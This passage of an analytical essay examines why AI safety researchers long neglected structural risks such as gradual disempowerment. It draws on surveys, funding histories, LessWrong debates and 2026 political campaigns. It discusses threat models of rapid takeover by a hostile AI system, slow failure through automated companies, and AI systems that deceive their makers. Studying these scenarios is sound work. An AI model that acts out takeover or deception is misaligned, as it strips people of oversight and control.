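She also suggested two reasons why research on existential risks and research on social risks had grown apart. Researchers on existential risk historically thought in terms of a single agent acting on its environment, while ethics researchers studied many kinds of software. Prominent writers on existential risk also often held rationalist, effective altruist or longtermist views, which some ethics researchers found problematic or irrelevant, so some of the reluctance may have been on the ethicists' side.

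Kulveit and colleagues quote her definition in their survey of related work. Her theory requires fragile institutions and a triggering event, whereas in theirs people may lose control of institutions without a crisis, even as those institutions become richer and more efficient. Her theory also does not rely on AI replacing people in almost every role. So someone who knew both literatures had already produced a structural account of existential risk, but it lacked the most original part of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

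### Whether reading this work would have helped

Someone familiar with this work might have written the argument about economies and states several years sooner, because its parts were already in print. By 2021, Zuboff had written about companies that no longer need the public, Acemoglu about automation and democracy, and Leggett about corporations and superintelligence. Many rationalists already assumed that AI would eventually do nearly all human work, and combining that assumption with these writings would have produced most of the argument.

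However, the people who knew the critical literature best rarely took that step, because most of them were writing about limited AI. Whittaker attributed recent progress to corporate resources, and Chiang treated superintelligence as a fantasy that revealed something about its believers. Assuming that AI would stay limited suited the software they were studying, and it implied that human labour would always be needed somewhere. Safety researchers assumed the opposite, and they could have read Tilly without getting into a dispute with AI ethicists. Their community already had some of the relevant ideas but was slow to combine them. In 2016, a year before Chiang's essay, Scott Alexander had described groups of automated companies that might form self-sufficient parts of the economy.

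AI ethics also had gaps. An essay from the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that monopoly in AI depends on fixed capital, computing power and labour at least as much as on data, and that academics had largely neglected these factors. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) examined corporate influence over FAccT itself, including the subjects it keeps out of the research record, and concluded that the conference neglected the people whom algorithms harm most. Safety researchers would not have found a full account of corporate power at FAccT, because the field was still arguing about its own dependence on companies.

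Reading the critics would more certainly have changed the content of safety researchers' work than its timing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence by, for example, tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Companies hold most of that information. Whittaker had explained why they might not share it, and why the academics best placed to ask for it may depend on the same companies for computing power. The paper mentions research as another institution that AI could affect, but leaves it out of the main analysis. If the analysis included Whittaker's argument, it would count independent research among the safeguards that could fail early, before anyone has measured the loss of the others.

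## Other explanations for the missing work, and what the timing shows

AI safety researchers may have neglected structural failure for reasons unrelated to LessWrong's rules or AI ethics. Perhaps they expected a sudden catastrophe, started with the simplest technical case, lacked the right training, saw no solution, or had funders and employers who wanted something else. Under each explanation, we would expect different people to study structural failure at different times, so we can check the explanations against what people wrote and when.

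### Belief in a sudden takeover

People who expected a single AI system to take over the world within weeks of becoming capable enough had a good reason to study the system's goals and leave tax policy to others. If they were right, the effect of automation on wages over the following thirty years would hardly matter. But if this belief was the main obstacle to structural work, we would expect people who anticipated slower change to have done that work, and more of it to have appeared as the belief lost support.

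Christiano and Critch, who wrote two of the community's best-known accounts of slow failure, fit this prediction well. Christiano mostly rejected the idea that power would be highly concentrated when companies deployed advanced AI, and Critch's "production web" story involves many companies.

The dates fit less well. Seventy-five researchers from leading AI safety and governance organisations answered a survey in August 2020 that asked them to suppose AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely various causes were. The median estimate for rapid takeover by one hostile system was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, about the same as for war, for deliberate misuse, and for a slow failure in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals. The median for unlisted scenarios was 20 per cent. Individual answers varied greatly, but 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered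 their estimate for rapid takeover since entering the field.

By 2020, the typical respondent thought slow failure about as likely as sudden takeover, but *Gradual Disempowerment* did not appear until more than four years later. Belief in a sudden takeover probably explains much of the neglect in the community's first decade. It is a poor explanation for the early 2020s, unless the people who still held that belief also chose what others worked on.

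### One AI and one principal

Critch traced part of the neglect to a research agenda that MIRI released in December 2014. The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, divided the work into designing highly reliable agents, designing agents that tolerate their makers' mistakes, and teaching an agent human values. The first part included decision theory and reasoning about logical facts one has not yet worked out. All three parts are about how to build an artificial agent, not about the companies or governments that would own it.

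Critch thought it was sensible to start with one AI that serves one principal (the person or organisation it acts for), since mathematicians learn to begin with the simplest nontrivial example. He guessed that MIRI's friends then defended this starting point for too long because outsiders were still dismissing the whole subject. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, for instance, compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. While people were saying such things, it seemed more urgent to insist that an AI could have the wrong goals than to ask whose goals it should have.

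A commenter thought the explanation didn't need MIRI's history, since researchers in almost every field avoid situations with many parties because these are harder to study.

If researchers started with the simplest case and worked up, they would have added a second AI or a second principal long before they reached labour markets and government ministries. That would explain why Christiano could point to so much work on game theory and bargaining and none on wages, even if no one was afraid of politics. But it doesn't explain why *Inadequate Equilibria*, which was already about real institutions, said so little about who profited from their failures.

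### Lack of expertise and of visible solutions

Some researchers thought the subject was important but left it to others. One told Critch that a good future depended on solving two problems. The first was that AI systems would probably end up with unstable goals that nobody intended, and the second was how people would use such systems in a complicated, competitive world. He thought neither was close to being solved. He worked on the first because he might have something useful to add, but he had "nothing intelligent to say" about the second. Another commenter had made the same choice and left these questions to the governance researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

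This is a good reason for an individual, but it doesn't explain why so few members of the community had something to say about the second problem. Critch had suggested that a forum wary of politics would attract people who dislike politics or find it difficult. If he was right, the lack of expertise was partly a result of the norm and is not a fully separate explanation. The community's origins among programmers and mathematicians could also have contributed to the lack of expertise.

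In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, called AI safety "a structural problem" and said that almost all technical work ignored the task of supporting governance. He thought AI ethics researchers had a lot of relevant expertise, but as far as he could tell, nobody in his own community understood their field very well. This supports the idea that safety researchers missed useful expertise because of the gap between the fields, though Krueger was describing ignorance rather than hostility.

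Krueger's talk also shows how much structural analysis a technical researcher can do with basic economics, in an argument that people can follow without reading sociology or taking a political side. A company has no reason to release an AI that hardly works. As the system improves, it becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy, and Krueger called the period in between the "ditch of danger". If a system could earn its owner a billion dollars with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the owner would receive all the money but bear only a tiny part of the risk. He said he personally wouldn't release it, but that if such systems existed "we're probably all going to die very quickly", since others presumably would.

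Critch also thought people tend to ignore a problem until they can imagine solving it. For years, when MIRI's staff described the alignment problem, listeners would ask what a solution could look like, and when they got no answer they decided the problem wasn't real. Critch believed the problem of designing AI to help people cooperate was now in a similar position, and he hoped a 2020 paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, would change this by setting out questions researchers could work on.

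If he was right, research should follow the appearance of clear problems rather than changes in forum rules. Researchers had a list of clear problems in cooperation between AI systems from 2020, but no such list for the decline of human influence over the state. But a community that had worked on alignment for years without expecting a solution soon was presumably less prone than most to the habit he described, so it can hardly be the main explanation.

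### Money and careers

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that Open Philanthropy's money determined what people came to think of as alignment. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000. The Future of Life Institute had received twice as much the year before, and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley received ten times as much at about the same time. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, groups at universities almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million. In return for the OpenAI grant, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, got a seat on OpenAI's board.

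Ngo thinks the grants followed prestige. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that MIRI's theoretical work "has not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would not attract many newcomers. Ngo objects that those researchers did not yet take the danger seriously. He acknowledges that he now does this kind of theoretical research himself, so readers could suspect him of promoting his own field.

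Others disputed parts of Ngo's account. Wei Dai, one of LessWrong's earliest prominent writers, said Ngo had underestimated how bad people, and MIRI in particular, are at strategy. He believed MIRI was still planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that more money in 2016 would have paid for the attempt. Another reader thought alignment had fallen behind mainly because it was harder than making AI more capable.

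Even if Ngo is right about prestige, the grants he compares do little to explain why structural work was missing. More money for MIRI would have paid for more decision theory, not studies of labour or the state. When Open Philanthropy and other donors paid for governance work, funding outpaced publications. The $30 million grant matters instead because a donor with a seat on OpenAI's board might have hesitated to fund research on whether OpenAI had too much power. But the totals don't show that this happened, and even one proposal rejected for that reason would be stronger evidence.

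Employment may have had more influence than grants. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong. Safety researchers who work for an AI company have an obvious reason not to study its political influence. Ngo writes in the second post of *What just happened?* that local incentives and differences in power steer almost everyone working to make AI more capable, though he is more hopeful about at least some alignment researchers.

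If this explanation is right, structural work should come mostly from outside the companies. Critch and Krueger are academics, which fits, but Christiano was working at OpenAI when he wrote *What failure looks like*. His post is about companies in general, and a similar one about OpenAI would be stronger evidence against the explanation.

### How colleagues avoided the disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, had discussed its argument with many colleagues before the paper came out. In February 2025, soon after publishing it, he wrote on LessWrong that they tended to avoid the argument without refuting it.

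Some people answered concerns about one part of society by relying on another. When Kulveit said that an automated economy would stop serving people, they said the state would redistribute the money. When he asked why a state that no longer needed its citizens would do that, they pointed to culture or voters, and when asked about culture, they returned to the economy or the state. Each reply sounds reasonable alone, but it assumes that some other system will still be responsive to people, and the paper argues that the economy, the state and culture could all fail together.

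Other colleagues soon turned the conversation to more familiar risks, such as an AI that deceives its makers. Some expected future AI systems to solve the problem, and thought people now only needed to make those systems trustworthy. Kulveit also blamed incentives, since people's jobs often give them reasons to work on something else.

His account is some of the best evidence on this question because he watched people respond to the argument that the community is supposed to have neglected. But he mentions neither the norm against politics nor mistrust of AI ethics, and he says he does not know why people reacted as they did. Their reactions fit several rival explanations. People who expect a sudden takeover would naturally focus on deceptive AI, and people trained to align one system would want to align it first and then ask it for help. Colleagues who knew little political science might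 trust the state because they hadn't studied what keeps states responsive.

Kulveit didn't mention the norm, though he was free to blame it and was writing on the site where it had applied. His silence is only weak evidence against the discouragement claim, because people who have absorbed a norm may change the subject without thinking of the norm, and a listener couldn't tell whether it had influenced them.

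### What structural work followed

The discouragement claim predicts that structural work would increase after LessWrong relaxed its attitude to politics. If commercial success or government interest mattered more, the increase should have followed those instead.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Christiano publishes *What failure looks like*; Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe structural risk |
| 2021 | Critch publishes the story of the production web |
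| About 2021 | LessWrong's team stops discouraging posts on US politics |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March to November 2023 | Pause letter, statement on extinction, US executive order, British summit |
| Early 2024 | Kasirzadeh describes accumulative existential risk |
| January 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues publish *Gradual Disempowerment* |

The two works from 2019 appeared while LessWrong still discouraged political posts, so the norm did not stop everyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe published elsewhere, but *What failure looks like* appeared on LessWrong.

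*Gradual Disempowerment* came out three or four years after the rule was relaxed, but only about two years after ChatGPT and just over a year after the British summit. Kasirzadeh's paper followed the debates of 2023 by a few months. The examples of structural work that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite are just as recent. On dates alone, structural work followed commercial AI and government interest more closely than it followed the relaxation of the rule.

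Ngo's experience supports the same conclusion. When a reader welcomed his later appeal for more political thinking, he replied that the attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 had done the most to shake him out of complacency. He ranked Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter as probably second, and was struck that anyone could get so much power for $44 billion. Both events concerned control of powerful companies and were unrelated to forum rules.

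The dates are only limited evidence. The change at LessWrong was incomplete, and a habit that had lasted more than a decade would not disappear at once, so little might have changed for years even if the norm had been harmful. The LessWrong team was also responding to the growing importance of politics, so the same outside events may have caused both the change at LessWrong and the new research.

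The whole field was growing fast too, so structural papers would have become more common even if their share had stayed the same.

Economists such as Korinek, Stiglitz and Acemoglu had written on the subject before ChatGPT was released. Its success may have persuaded safety researchers that ordinary companies would spread AI through the economy, but the ideas were already available. The dates alone cannot show whether most of the community didn't use those ideas earlier because of the norm of avoiding politics, because they expected a sudden takeover, or because they were unfamiliar with the ideas.

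### Ngo's call for political thinking, and the replies

Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, argued that the movement had become powerful enough to do serious damage if it misunderstood politics. He first gave the piece as a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, shortly before the 2024 US election. He said that people in the movement mainly developed ideas from about 2005 to 2013, then founded organisations and raised money, and were now influencing governments. They thought about the long-term future of AI, he said, but "the next 20 years of politics, somehow doesn't feel as relevant".

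He used environmentalism as a warning, saying that environmentalists had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. He told his audience to take such claims at about 80 per cent of their stated strength. He said AI safety could do similar harm, for example by centralising control over AI in a way that made a takeover easier.

Ngo then offered his own theory of politics, in which technology makes talented people ever more influential while bureaucracy keeps growing. He thought these two forces would divide the people who worry about AI. Some want central control because they fear anarchy, in which any small group could use AI to build a biological weapon. Others want power spread widely because they fear that a few officials or companies will control everyone else. He associated the first group with Democrats and the second with Republicans and Musk, and hoped that strong checks and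 balances could satisfy both. This is the kind of analysis that critics said the community lacked, and LessWrong's moderators put it on the frontpage.

Readers soon found mistakes. Ngo had shown a chart in which the US economy grew by 55 per cent and Europe's by 35 per cent, and blamed European regulation for the gap. A reader pointed out that between 2000 and 2022 the American population grew by about 20 per cent and the European Union's by about 5 per cent. If the American population had grown only as fast as Europe's, the US economy would have grown by about 36 per cent (1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36), and almost the whole gap would disappear.

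Another reader asked why Ngo's chart of American government spending looked so different from the official series for federal spending. Ngo answered that the chart probably included state governments, but that this would not explain the whole difference. Someone had questioned the chart before, and Ngo had meant to check it but never had.

Other readers objected to his description of the left. They said left-wing critics had been attacking large technology companies over concentrated power for years, through antitrust campaigns and criticism of surveillance capitalism. Anyone who had read Zuboff or Whittaker would have known this. His mistake is a small example of how someone unfamiliar with that literature could go wrong, even while trying hard to think about power.

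Most of the discussion on LessWrong was about something else. Ngo had said that Musk wanted his company xAI to build "a maximally truth-seeking AI" and to decentralise control over information. One reader replied that Musk was plainly lying, cited reports that xAI's chatbot had been told to ignore sources critical of him, and asked, "What happened to rationality?" This reply started a thread that contains 16 of the post's 23 comments, including an argument about what counts as written evidence and an offer by Habryka to bet that Musk would openly endorse censorship within a year. Ngo eventually agreed that he should have distinguished between what a political group says and what it really wants. He thought it was more accurate to say that people favour decentralisation until they can centralise power themselves.

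This is close to what Yudkowsky warned about in 2007. A current partisan example took up most of the conversation, leaving little room to discuss how to govern AI. Ngo said some of his provocation was deliberate, because he cared more about changing a few people's minds deeply than about persuading the average listener. He later told a critic that he would try to write about political dynamics "more timelessly", as LessWrong's guidelines already recommended.

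The same discussion also supports the norm's critics. Readers corrected the population figures and the picture of the left only because Ngo had published his views. Otherwise, he might have kept using the same charts. The argument also gave him a clearer account of Musk's motives. The episode is better evidence for Yudkowsky's narrow advice about examples than for avoiding politics altogether.

### Coalitions and campaign money in 2026

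By 2026 much of the movement had stopped avoiding politics. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field had long worked through private conversations with executives and policymakers, partly out of fear that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. In March Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

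Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on superintelligence and binding rules. Some people had advised the group to talk about "current issues" instead of extinction. They apparently thought that politicians would not listen, and on these numbers they were wrong. Their caution had nothing to do with partisan bias.

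Organisers from outside the community want it to work with people who have more ordinary complaints about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw far larger crowds than talk of extinction. He also accused the safety community of "anti-politics". He saw the ordinary complaints as symptoms of a single problem, that billionaire investors and executives concentrate power and answer to nobody. Ethics researchers such as Whittaker had been saying something similar for years, but McCoy presented it as a way to win votes rather than a subject for research.

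Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement would take up everyone's complaints and neglect the risk of human extinction. In mid-2026, he described what he saw as an early case in *The Flood*. Two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had drafted a nearly 300-page bill that would turn the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthen the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, opposed the bill and ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the advertisements left out the bill's safety benefits and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings.

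Leicht liked the bill and admits that this biases him. He attributes the group's position to its allies, who include labour unions, child-safety groups and populists from both parties. Few of them would give up state laws in exchange for rules on the most advanced systems. He fears that politicians who care about safety but disagree with the coalition on other matters will decide it is safer to say nothing. This resembles the old worry on LessWrong that political conflict drives away people who don't fit either side, but Leicht is worried about losing legislators.

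Elections have produced similar problems. In a Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, the political network Public First supported Alex Bores, who was known for his work on AI safety, while the industry-backed Leading the Future tried to defeat him. Despite $19 million spent on his behalf, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Leicht says that such contests frighten other candidates away from the subject of AI. Scott Alexander had warned effective altruists in 2015 that money spent on opposite sides of a political fight can cancel out, and much of the money in this race seems to have done so.

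None of this spending pays for research on political economy, although a movement allied with unions will probably hear more about wages than one that talks mainly to programmers. The next large donors may also be divided over such research. Leicht expects many of them to be employees of AI companies who become rich when their companies go public. Some already think job loss should be the central priority, while others consider economic policy a distraction from technical safety. Both groups will hold most of their wealth in shares of the companies whose power a political economist would want to study.
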